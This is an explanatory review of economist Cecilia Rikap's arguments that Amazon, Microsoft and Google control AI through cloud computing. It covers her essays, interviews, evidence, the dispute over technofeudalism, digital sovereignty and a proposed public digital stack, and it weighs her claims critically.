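# Cecilia Rikap's public commentary on AI and the power of Big Tech

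## Who Cecilia Rikap is and where she writes and speaks

Cecilia Rikap is an Argentine economist who studies how large companies come to control knowledge, data and computing power. She is an associate professor of economics at University College London (UCL) and head of research at its Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. She is also a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. Since 2021 she has argued to general audiences that a few technology companies hold a kind of power that competition law does not cover. Her recent work applies this argument mainly to artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control AI through the computing power they rent out, often without owning the firms that build it.

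Rikap, born in 1984, took her doctorate at the University of Buenos Aires, held postdoctoral posts in France and taught international political economy at City, University of London, before she moved to UCL. She published two academic books in 2021: *Capitalism, Power and Innovation*, which won the Joan Robinson Prize of the European Association for Evolutionary Political Economy in 2023, and *The Digital Innovation Race*, written with the economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall. Two more books followed in 2026. Verso published *The Rulers*, her account of corporate power, based on 112 interviews at very large firms, in August. Caja Negra, in Buenos Aires, published *Teoría de la dependencia digital* ("Theory of digital dependence"), which she wrote in Spanish and which opens with Argentina's AI plans. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, is funding her research project on whom AI serves with a £294,000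 grant for 2025 to 2027.

### Clouds, monopoly and rent

Rikap's argument depends on a few ideas that she usually explains quickly. Cloud computing means using software, hardware and platforms over the internet instead of running them on one's own machines. The cloud is physically a set of data centres, which are large buildings full of servers that belong to someone else. A customer who rents only storage and processing power buys infrastructure as a service. Other customers also rent ready-made tools, such as databases or image recognition. In *Big Tech*, a 2022 essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Rikap put companies' spending on cloud infrastructure at $6.5 billion in 2012 and $178 billion in 2021. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 65% of that business.

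In *Teoría de la dependencia digital*, Rikap explains why AI depends on this by comparing making AI to baking a cake. The ingredients are algorithms, data and digital infrastructure, and all three are necessary. An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers run large quantities of data through it and adjust the parameters until its predictions improve. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that people once bought mainly for video games, do this well. Rikap dates the turning point to 2012, when researchers from the University of Toronto presented AlexNet, an image-recognition model they had trained on linked GPUs. Developers have since worked on the principle that models improve with more data and more parameters, which require more processing.

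AI models need computing power after training too. Each question that someone puts to ChatGPT is answered by processors in a data centre. A firm that cannot afford its own data centres has to rent computing power to build its model and for as long as anyone uses it. Rikap considers the obvious exception, models such as DeepSeek R1 that need less processing. She attributes the lower requirement to distillation, in which developers start from what an existing model has already learned, and points out that even these models need GPUs to finish training and to run. She also writes that AI models do not reason or plan and are only very good predictors. Her economic argument does not need that claim, because customers would depend at least as heavily on whoever rents out the processors if the models did reason.

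In *Digital Monopolies*, an essay in *New Left Review* in early 2023, Rikap treats monopoly as a relation of power between those who enjoy a thing and those they deprive of it. She finds the same conception in England's Statute of Monopolies of 1623. In a textbook, a monopoly is a market with one seller, who can keep the price above the competitive level. By that definition the cloud is an oligopoly, because three big sellers have roughly two thirds of the market and smaller ones share the rest. Rikap's "intellectual monopoly", a firm's lasting control over knowledge and data that many others helped to produce, is a monopoly in her sense. Several firms can each hold one at the same time, so competition between Amazon and Microsoft does not by itself refute her argument.

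Economists use "rent" to mean the income owners collect above their costs because they control something others need. A landowner whose field is beside a new railway station can charge more for it without doing any more work. Intellectual rent comes from controlling knowledge or data instead of land. Rikap says the cloud yields so much of it because the same code can serve many customers at once, so supplying one more costs almost nothing. This is true of the code but much less true of the processors and electricity each customer uses, and by Rikap's own account AI uses a lot of both.

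In her essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Rikap also makes the stronger claim that the cloud is a *natural* monopoly. Economists use that term for a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could, as with an electricity grid. Rikap argues that AI algorithms improve as they process more data, so if more companies competed, each would process less and have a worse product. She concludes that competition would reduce efficiency and that public control is the better remedy. Her first premise is doubtful, because a trained model does not normally change its parameters while it answers a customer. The provider has to keep the customer's data and train the model further on it, and a contract can forbid that. Rikap therefore goes too far in writing that it is impossible to limit such learning when a company processes other people's data.

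### The essays, from patents to sovereignty

Her first widely available op-ed, *Intellectual monopoly capitalism*, was about the private capture of knowledge in general and hardly about AI. She wrote it with Cédric Durand, an economist at the University of Geneva, and the online magazine Social Europe published it on 5 October 2021. Their examples included the drug company Gilead, which patented the Covid-19 treatment remdesivir after publicly funded university research, and Apple, which gave up its own factories but kept control of its suppliers. They reported that the share of intangible assets among S&P 500 companies had risen from 17% in 1975 to 90% in 2020. (Such estimates usually count as intangible any part of a company's market value that its physical and financial assets do not explain, so investors' optimism also raises the figure.) They argued that antitrust action would fall short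 because the problem was wider than market share or Big Tech. They called for yearly audits of large algorithmic systems, generous patent waivers and a digital commons of data, algorithms and infrastructure.

In the op-ed, Durand and Rikap took the term "intellectual monopoly capitalism" from the Italian economist Ugo Pagano, who had used it in the title of a 2014 journal article, although Wikipedia's article *Cecilia Rikap* says she coined "intellectual monopolies". Rikap's addition was to apply the idea to data and the cloud, which took up only a couple of paragraphs in 2021. According to the op-ed, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba held 4.9% of the world's stored data in their public clouds in 2015 and 22.8% in 2020.

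Within a year, the cloud had become Rikap's main subject. In *Enclosing the internet*, also published in Social Europe, on 6 September 2022, she began with the companies' quarterly results, in which the cloud was the good news, and then turned to their customers. Netflix had acknowledged that it could not easily leave Amazon's cloud. Her main case was Siemens, the European company with the most AI patents. It had launched MindSphere, its own cloud platform for data from the machines it sells, and a year later Amazon Web Services took over part of the platform's development. Rikap saw two dangers. The cloud companies were already entering Siemens's medical business and might become its rivals. Siemens also could use the rented code but not look inside it, so its engineers would learn little from it, whereas firms had learned from earlier generations of computing by adapting what they bought.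 Siemens is a good example because it is large and technically capable. But it is only one company, and Rikap was speculating when she wrote that it might keep cutting back its own work on MindSphere.

The essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking is a longer version of this op-ed and shares whole paragraphs with it. The news site ScheerPost had reposted the essay by 12 October 2022. These should count as one instance of Rikap making the case. In the essay, she adds that cloud providers can see which customers are suddenly using more storage and processing, and so learn early which businesses are promising enough to fund, copy or buy. Her example is Nuance, a medical transcription company that already ran services on Microsoft's infrastructure when Microsoft agreed to buy it for $19.7 billion. The sequence fits her account, but it does not establish that Microsoft used information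 from its cloud to choose the target, since Nuance was a well-known company with more than 1,000 patents. Rikap ended the op-ed by calling for the European Union (EU) to fund a public cloud, though she conceded that "the chances are that Europe will never catch up". She ended the essay by proposing an international public consortium instead.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Rikap applied her existing argument to it in *Intellectual monopolization on steroids*, a short piece written in February 2024 for a blog of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. She argued that the excitement over ChatGPT had sped up the adoption of AI and with it the use of the three companies' clouds. She also added start-ups to her argument. Young AI firms, she wrote, bear the risk of developing an expensive technology, while the large companies that back them keep control of the field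 and take the profits. Her main example was Microsoft, which has supported OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, since 2019. Nearly everything she has written since the piece emphasizes the influence of large companies over organizations they do not own.

*Phenomenal World*, an online publication on political economy, published Rikap's essay "Breaking Up Google" on 16 October 2024. In a piece for the German magazine *Surplus*, she called Google both a natural and an intellectual monopoly and concluded that its power should be under democratic control. *Surplus* also ran an interview with her under a headline that translates as "We all produce AI, but only a few profit". Her other outlets include the Latin American journal *Nueva Sociedad* and the magazine *Third World Resurgence*.

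By 2026 she was writing mostly about states. She uses "digital sovereignty" to mean democratic control, by states and their people, of the technologies essential to their lives and self-government. On 29 June 2026 Tech Policy Press published *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?*, which she wrote with Vali Stan, a research fellow on her Luminate-funded project. They argued that the measures the European Commission had proposed that month would still let American cloud companies sell to European governments through subsidiaries in Europe. They added that keeping European administrations dependent on American technology suits the US government as well as the companies. In 2022 Rikap had treated the Commission as the body that might build an alternative, if it had the courage. Now she and Stan accused it of "epistemic capture", meaning that officials have come to see the problem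 as the companies describe it.

In *Teoría de la dependencia digital*, Rikap applies the same concern to a poorer country, Argentina. She opens with a July 2024 television interview in which President Javier Milei promised to make Argentina one of the world's four AI hubs. Milei offered cheap energy, the cold climate of the south and a large supply of young programmers. Rikap agrees that the programmers are talented, and credits decades of public support for computing and software. But she denies that their work prepares them to build the most advanced AI. She asks in the book whether AI on Milei's terms would lead to development at all.

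### Interviews and talks

Fewer of her talks and interviews from before 2025 are on record. Slides are available from an early lecture, *The Political Crossroads of Digital Capitalism* (2022), in which she covered the concentration of digital markets and the European Commission's industrial policy for AI. On 2 January 2025 she was the guest on Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the technology industry. In the episode, *How Cloud Giants Cement Their Power*, she and the host, Paris Marx, discussed how companies come to depend on the three major cloud providers and how generative AI deepens that dependence. The Spanish newspaper El País published an interview on 26 January whose headline quotes her comparing Microsoft and Google to salt, because "they're on every plate". In March she was a guest on another podcast, Future Histories.

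In a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute on 11 March 2025, *Who rules the AI age?*, Rikap extended her argument beyond technology firms. She named Disney, L'Oréal, Nestlé, Pfizer, Toyota and Walmart among the companies that run their data and AI on Big Tech clouds, for purposes ranging from research to managing workers. She argued that these companies depend on Big Tech but also benefit, because their alliances, though unequal, strengthen both sides against everyone else. She said states are becoming dependent in a similar way as they move to the cloud, except the United States and China, which deal with Big Tech on more equal terms.

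Marx invited her back twice. In *Why Countries Must Fight for Digital Sovereignty*, on 21 August 2025, they discussed how dependence on American technology companies harms other countries. In *How Cloud Giants Wield Their Power Against Us All*, on 30 July 2026, days before *The Rulers* came out, they discussed how networks of corporate power influence global politics and the economy. Marx and Rikap are allies. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), a policy paper with Marx, Rikap and Durand among its lead authors, sets out a public alternative to the cloud companies. The episodes are a good guide to Rikap's views but a poor source of objections to them.

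## Intellectual monopoly: control of AI firms without owning them

Rikap's claim that the cloud giants control AI firms they do not own builds on "intellectual monopoly capitalism", a term Ugo Pagano introduced in 2014 when writing about patents and other intellectual property. Many factories can use the same formula at once, so its owner can exclude people everywhere, while the owner of a building can only keep them out of that building. In their 2021 op-ed for Social Europe, Durand and Rikap quote Pagano's description of intellectual property as a legal monopoly that can extend to the whole world economy.

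Durand and Rikap added three ways of building such a monopoly that depend less on the law. Companies do research with universities and keep the commercial results. They collect data that nobody else has and use it to improve their algorithms. They also coordinate long supply chains, as Apple does, and only the coordinator knows how all the pieces fit together. Secrecy matters as much as patents, because a patent is public and expires, while a company can keep a dataset or code hidden indefinitely. An innovator's extra profit normally ends when others copy the innovation, but Rikap's intellectual monopolist uses each lead to get the next one, so the extra profit lasts.

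### Why she thinks a break-up is not enough

An ordinary monopolist has power over the buyers in a market, and the usual remedies are fines, bans on certain contracts and, in extreme cases, a break-up. In August 2024 a US judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Rikap argued in *Breaking Up Google* (2024), an essay for Phenomenal World, that forcing Google to sell parts of its search business would not solve the problem. She considers search a natural monopoly, like the cloud, so she thinks a dozen smaller engines would each be worse and the main winners would be Microsoft and Apple. In her view, the new companies could also keep sharing data and research by contract, as Alibaba and the payments company Ant Group do in China although they are legally separate.

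Rikap would rather treat Google as a public utility, with caps on advertising prices and space, and a tax in each country on the money it makes from people's data. She admits that the US would probably reject the tax and that Google would still profit from society's knowledge.

Her point about scale is more convincing for search than for the cloud, but several companies can learn from the same searches if the law makes Google share them. In September 2025, Mehta declined to break Google up and instead ordered it to give competitors some of its search data. Her point about contracts is weaker. Antitrust authorities can examine and forbid an agreement between two companies, but they can do little about what two departments of one company share with each other. A break-up would therefore make the sharing easier to police. It would not affect Google's dealings with universities and start-ups,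 which Rikap cares about most.

### The dispute over technofeudalism

In *Capitalism as Usual?*, a 2023 *New Left Review* essay, Rikap took a position between Durand and the writer Evgeny Morozov on whether the digital giants have moved beyond capitalism. Durand argued in his 2020 book *Technoféodalisme* that these companies increasingly profit by capturing rents, much as feudal lords did, and less by innovating. Morozov replied that capitalism has always relied partly on force and political privilege, so it doesn't need a new name.

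Rikap calls the intellectual monopolist a "proactive rentier". A lord could collect dues from land without improving it, but Microsoft has to continue spending on research and data centres to keep its lead. She ranked the company fourth in the world for business spending on research and development. She also insists that companies still exploit workers, but thinks innovations now spread less because firms cannot learn from the code they rent. She expects slower growth as a result.

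The economist Yanis Varoufakis, who uses the feudal comparison, differs from Rikap on which services yield rents. In *Cloud capital vs AI*, Varoufakis (2025) contrasted Alexa, Amazon's free voice assistant, with ChatGPT. Users come to trust Alexa, and it steers them to products on which Amazon keeps up to 40% of the price, which he calls a cloud rent. He treats ChatGPT as an ordinary paid service. Rikap sees rents in paid AI services as well, and in her account other companies pay most of them.

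### From shared knowledge to rent

Her argument about AI has five steps:

1. Universities, public bodies, volunteer programmers and ordinary internet users produce the knowledge and data that AI needs.
2. A few companies capture much of it by hiring the researchers, patenting or hiding the results and storing the data.
3. AI start-ups take these companies' investment and rent their computing power, because they cannot afford their own data centres.
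4. The start-ups then sell their models through the same clouds, where business customers already keep their data.
5. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore steer what the start-ups work on and collect rent along the way.

Rikap calls the last step control beyond ownership, and she develops the idea in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report that the British think tank Common Wealth published in 2024. She compares it to franchising. A hotel brand may own none of the hotels that carry its name, but it tells them how to operate and takes a share of their revenue. Amazon does something similar in its online marketplace for cloud software, which had 6,783 registered partners in January 2023. It limits how much sellers can raise their prices each year and takes one to three months to approve a change. This gives Amazon real control over sellers' prices and contracts,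 but no direct say in their research.

*Who learns and who profits in the era of AI?*, which first appeared in July 2023, opens with Rikap asking a chatbot about the refund for a cancelled flight. The chatbot does not understand and replies that it is new and still learning. Rikap makes the rest of her case with ChatGPT, but the airline also illustrates it. If the airline replaced its chatbot with a model rented from a cloud company, it would pay for answers to its passengers' questions, and its engineers, like those at Siemens, would learn little. The cloud company would collect the fee and, if the contract allowed it, use the conversations to train the next version.

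Rikap cites an Amazon lawyer who told staff not to give ChatGPT confidential information, because OpenAI might train on it. The warning supports her claim that users' questions are valuable, but it also shows that a large customer can notice the problem and protect itself, which an airline's passengers cannot easily do. Rikap also worries that people will lose the ability to learn as chatbots "spoonfeed" them answers, but she offers no measurements of this.

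### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI is the main case in the Common Wealth report. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI changed from a non-profit into a company that could pay investors a limited return. Some of its researchers left over the changes and founded Anthropic. Part of Microsoft's money took the form of credit for its own cloud, Azure, where OpenAI trained and ran its models. Microsoft later added $2 billion and, by Rikap's account, pressed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced models for a while and make a product out of the one it had. The product was ChatGPT. After its success Microsoft committed a further $10 billion, and Rikap put its stake at 49%. (Microsoft said in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of its profits.)

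Microsoft got more than a financial return. It had ChatGPT's technology months before the public did and built it into its own software. It also offered other customers the computing set-up it had developed for OpenAI as a service. Its agreement kept OpenAI from offering ChatGPT through other clouds. Competitors such as Salesforce, which might not want to buy AI from Microsoft, could buy it from OpenAI instead, and Microsoft still benefited.

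Most of this is privileged access, which a large investor can often negotiate. The pressure to make ChatGPT is the most important part of the case for Rikap's thesis. It differs from privileged access because Microsoft would have changed what OpenAI's researchers did.

Her report opens with the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and he returned to his old job five days after the dismissal. Rikap concludes that OpenAI was a "satellite" of Microsoft. But a board under Microsoft's control would probably not have dismissed Altman, and the offer was a threat only because OpenAI's staff were willing to leave. Microsoft had a lot of influence over OpenAI in a crisis, but that doesn't mean it ran the company.

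### The evidence

According to Verso, Rikap used data about investment, acquisitions, open-source software, patents and AI conferences for *The Rulers*, in addition to the 112 interviews. She had already published figures on most of these topics, and some support her argument more strongly than others.

She has put the three companies' share of the cloud market at about 65% since 2022, and Jacobin's review of the book, *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026), gives the same figure. Recent estimates are a little lower. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their joint third-quarter share at 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported the same firm's estimates for the third quarter of 2026, which were 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, or 61% together. Amazon had lost three percentage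 points in a year and Google had gained three. Customers' quarterly spending had grown by 55% to $168 billion, so the three companies were keeping most of a much bigger market.

These figures show that the market is concentrated, but not how easily a customer can leave or whether the seller influences what the customer does. They are also an imperfect guide to who owns the machines, because Synergy now counts Anthropic as a cloud provider with 2% of the market, although Anthropic leases computing capacity from others.

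Rikap's best-known investment figure is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. If this includes Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI, that one deal was more than half of their contribution. She also used Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, to map who had invested in AI companies since ChatGPT's release. Google had funded the third most companies, after Techstars and Y Combinator, and Microsoft came tenth. At least one tech giant appeared in every group of investors on her map except those for healthcare. Rikap concluded from this that the giants were "controlling most of the AI start-ups' universe", but that does not follow, because an investor can be among a company's five largest and still have a small stake and no say in its research. She does not claim that Techstars and Y Combinator control the field, though both had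 funded more AI companies than Google.

The acquisitions are easier to interpret. Google has bought more than 200 companies, including the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. These purchases gave it control through ownership, so they are not evidence that tech giants control companies they have not bought.

Rikap measures the capture of knowledge by comparing scientific papers with patents. Between 2012 and 2021, 88% of Microsoft's 15,170 papers had a co-author from another organisation, while Microsoft shared only 518 of its 35,233 patents, about 1.5%. She finds a similar gap at Google. However, the patents do not necessarily come from the research in the papers, and Microsoft may have developed most of them by itself. Showing that it took the results of joint work would require tracing particular patents back to particular collaborations.

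In Rikap's data from 14 leading AI conferences, Google and Microsoft had the most central positions in the network of organisations that presented together. About 100 universities and public research bodies had scholars who also worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. In 2022 Google employees held nine of the 39 places on the organising committee of NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference. Companies with this many people in a field are likely to affect what others think is worth studying. Rikap goes further and writes that committee members "get to define" which papers succeed, but their membership alone does not show that they favoured their employers' interests. The network data also end in 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

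Interviews are the best source for what the other data leave out, such as why a company chose a cloud or what it feared would happen if it left. Rikap's interviewees told her, for example, that even multinationals struggled to hire people who could develop AI. But managers may not know the terms of other companies' deals, and her figure of 49% for OpenAI came from interviewees. *Big AI* (2024), a study led by van der Vlist, independently supports the broader picture. It examined the three companies' partnerships, investments and cloud products and described AI as deeply interdependent with them, though this means that the companies also depend on AI.

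### Does dependence amount to control?

A company depends on a supplier if losing that supplier would hurt it badly. The supplier controls the company only if it can use that dependence to change the company's decisions, such as which models to build. Rikap often treats dependence as proof of control. In a passage of *The Rulers* that Jacobin quotes, she calls the three companies "capable of controlling nearly every organization and nation reliant on AI". To judge that claim, we need to know whether the customer could switch suppliers and how much the supplier needs the customer.

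Anthropic is a good test of Rikap's argument because she used it as an example in 2024. Google had invested $300 million in the young company, and she argued that Anthropic could not have trained advanced models without a Big Tech sponsor. The company has since grown much larger. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, but also a jump in costs and a return to operating losses. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

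Anthropic's commitments are very strong evidence for Rikap's view that successful AI firms pass their income on to the owners of computing power. It is much less clear that those owners control Anthropic. A supplier that has built data centres for a customer this large needs the customer to keep paying. Anthropic also has some flexibility, since $213.8 billion of the commitments carry conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

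OpenAI's legal ties to Microsoft have loosened, but it remains a huge customer. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the restructured company and had given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. That right was one of the terms that had made Microsoft's earlier position look like control. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

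Elon Musk's xAI is a counterexample to the third step of the argument. Rikap wrote in 2024 that no institution could afford to produce advanced models without technology controlled by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, although she allowed that one might add Nvidia, which designs the chips. xAI builds its own data centres. It now belongs to SpaceX, which has 3% of the cloud market by Synergy's count. Very few start-ups could raise enough money to build their own data centres, so Rikap is still right about most of them. She also argued that relying on a different tech giant would leave a customer just as subordinate. That may be true, but then the group of dominant companies is larger than her three, and newcomers can join it.

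The hardest case for Rikap is models whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download. She responded to the Chinese start-up DeepSeek's release of its cheap R1 model, and the fall in American technology shares that came with it, in a *Nueva Sociedad* essay (Rikap 2025), published in French as *L'irruption de DeepSeek, ou la nécessité de repenser la souveraineté numérique*. She argued that Nvidia had reason to worry but the cloud giants did not, because they mainly sell cloud services and cheaper models lead more people to use AI. She had already pointed out that Meta, which has no public cloud of its own, relied on all three clouds to make its downloadable Llama models available.

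Rikap was right about the income. Amazon, Microsoft and Google soon offered R1 on their clouds and charged customers only for the computing they used, according to Campus Technology's *AWS, Microsoft, Google, Others Make DeepSeek-R1 AI Model Available on Their Platforms* (2025). Victor, in *Eyeing Higher Margins, AWS and Other Cloud Providers Embrace DeepSeek*, reported that the providers hoped to rent out more servers. But DeepSeek did not need them to reach users. It had its own popular app, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Tencent also offered its models on their clouds, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Giants Dash to Include DeepSeek's AI Into Their Offerings* (2025). The three American companies made money from R1 without any evident influence over DeepSeek's research. Because DeepSeek had given the knowledge away, they were charging for the use of machines, which in the terms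 of Rikap's Common Wealth report is an infrastructure rent and not an intellectual one.

Two of her predictions about such models look less certain now. In 2023 she thought other companies were highly unlikely to be able to adapt open models to their needs, and in 2025 she doubted that companies and governments would trust DeepSeek with their data. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen models, many of which can be downloaded, and called them fast and cheap. Airbnb is only one company, with many engineers of its own, and a company like it may still run such models on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's machines. But no cloud company can take the weights away from a company that has them, and that company can move them to another provider or to its own servers.

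## Digital sovereignty and a public alternative to the cloud companies

In *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty*, a policy brief for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), Rikap (2025) argues that digital sovereignty, or democratic control of essential technologies, means deciding which technologies to develop and why, and having people who understand them well enough to build them. This requires more of a country than the independence a company gains by running a model on its own servers. A government that bought a reliable service at a fair price would not meet this standard if it had no say in how the service developed.

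Many governments use "digital sovereignty" to mean only keeping data inside the country. The cloud giants can easily meet that demand, and Microsoft sells a "sovereign cloud" for the purpose. But an American company with a data centre in Amsterdam still has to obey American law. In Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, Nighat Nighat warns of a similar problem: servers that a state keeps abroad under its own law can be an old dependence relabelled as sovereignty. Rikap cares where data is kept, and would allow digital identity schemes only in state-owned data centres, but she cares more about who owns and governs the machines.

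She doesn't think buying from national companies is enough either. She considers parts of the digital economy natural monopolies, so she expects a dominant European company to have much the same power over its customers as Amazon has. In Jacobin's *Tech Companies Can't Build Public Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Vanja Carlsson similarly worries that public institutions may gain little autonomy because the EU still relies on private capital for its sovereignty plans. Rikap isn't asking Europe to win an AI race, and she concedes that it has little chance, in the short or medium term, of catching up with Nvidia in chip design or with the Taiwanese company TSMC in manufacturing.

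Alemanno (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, uses a less demanding definition of sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies, shape their terms and act with partners when someone threatens those terms. A Europe that could switch between several foreign suppliers might meet this definition, but it would not meet Rikap's, because companies would still decide what to build. Sovereignty in Alemanno's sense is enough to protect against being cut off. Rikap also objects to private control of technology in general, and would do so even if every supplier were European and reliable.

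### The companies and the US government

Rikap worries about American suppliers in particular because she thinks they form a ruling coalition with the US government. In Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government*, published on 26 August 2026, she calls them "frenemies", allies who also try to gain power over each other. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired a national commission on AI and security whose members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The government also promotes the companies abroad. Its 2025 AI Action Plan aims to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump threatened the EU with 100% tariffs if it agreed on a common digital tax.

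The government also makes demands of the companies. It took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, asked for 25% of Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China and got a temporary 71% discount from Google. But Rikap thinks the cloud giants have the upper hand. Microsoft's active contracts with the Department of Defense were worth about $1.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, which is tiny next to its annual revenue of $281.7 billion. Meanwhile, the military increasingly relies on cloud services it cannot inspect.

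This comparison leaves out the government's legal powers, which don't depend on how much it buys. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's most advanced models off the market. Anthropic is not a cloud giant, but the episode is hard to reconcile with Rikap's view that the state now follows the companies' lead.

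Rikap also sees the companies' influence in American AI rules, which she says have restricted some uses of AI but not its production. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 did not require developers to disclose their training data or model parameters. A few months earlier Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had suggested regulating AI by its applications, for example in health care or education. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, also recommended a focus on uses to British MPs in February 2026, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), although he supported some rules to help customers understand what a model can do.

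Rikap is right that Biden's order gave the public no say in which models companies developed, but saying that production was "left alone" is too strong, because the order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. It did not limit what they could build, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Cutting off access

Rikap draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for the idea that a state can use dependence as a weapon. They described how a government can exploit a network that its companies dominate, either by watching what passes through it (a "panopticon") or by denying others something they cannot get elsewhere (a "chokepoint"). Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks provided evidence of such surveillance. Rikap's main example of denied access is the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague.

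In the FEPS brief, Rikap wrote incorrectly that Microsoft had closed the court's account at the US government's request and that this had "completely paralysed" its work. Trump's sanctions targeted the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who had investigated Israel for war crimes. Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The headline attributed the halt to the sanctions, not to Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged to Danish media that the "sanctioned official" had been disconnected but said it had never suspended its services to the court.

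It is less clear who decided to disconnect Khan. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that, according to Microsoft, the decision followed consultation with the court. Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that the court made the decision, not Microsoft. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in the testimony and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

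By August 2026 Rikap had narrowed her claim to the suspension of the prosecutor's email. This version is much better supported, and it is enough for her argument because an American sanction still deprived a foreign official of an important working tool. Microsoft had promised in April 2025 to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, as Fortune reported. But a lawsuit may fail, and the promise did not obviously cover sanctions against one person. Companies can also cut off a state on their own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it was disabling some cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry, after a review of its own records supported parts of a Guardian report.

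The Anthropic case is about AI models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including a foreign employee, access to its Fable and Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that the flaw justified a recall. The order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

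Rikap reads the order as the government both using dependence as a weapon and showing its strength within the coalition. The second reading fits better, because American customers lost access too and the government's stated concern was security, not the policy of any foreign state. Still, Bove reported that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again before it lifted the controls. Whatever the motive, foreign users had to wait. Having already downloaded a capable model would have helped them, but keeping their data in their own countries would not have.

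### How much growth to expect

Rikap thinks the promise that AI will make economies grow much faster is exaggerated. Such growth would give governments an obvious reason to accept this dependence. In both the FEPS brief and the 2026 Common Wealth report, she cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity by a total of less than 0.53% over ten years, or about 0.05% a year. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

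Acemoglu's method, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), was to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take over or assist within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

He then lowered the result to below 0.53%, because much of the evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. The calculation leaves out entirely new products and any speedup in scientific research.

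AI has advanced a lot since Acemoglu chose those numbers. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent at the time matched a human professional on 2.5% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Companies will not automate every task that a model can do, but both of his inputs now look too low.

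Official statistics do not yet show a productivity boom. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That November, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Output per hour rises for many reasons besides AI, so the figure cannot confirm or refute gains as small as those Acemoglu forecast. Rikap can fairly say that large gains have not shown up yet, but she should not still have been using a 2024 forecast in August 2026 as though AI had not changed since.

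She also argues that part of American productivity is value captured from other countries. When a foreign company pays for software that researchers in many countries helped to create, the income can count as American output. This is plausible, but she does not estimate the size of the effect. In any case, her proposal doesn't depend on low growth. If AI turns out to be very productive, its owners will collect more rent. That would strengthen the case for a public alternative, but a country would also lose more by waiting for one.

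### The public-led digital stack

A "stack" is the set of layers behind a digital service, from cables and data centres up to the applications people use. Rikap and colleagues proposed a public stack in their December 2024 white paper, which drew on contributions from more than 40 people and organisations over less than two months. Rikap adapted the proposal for Europe in the FEPS brief.

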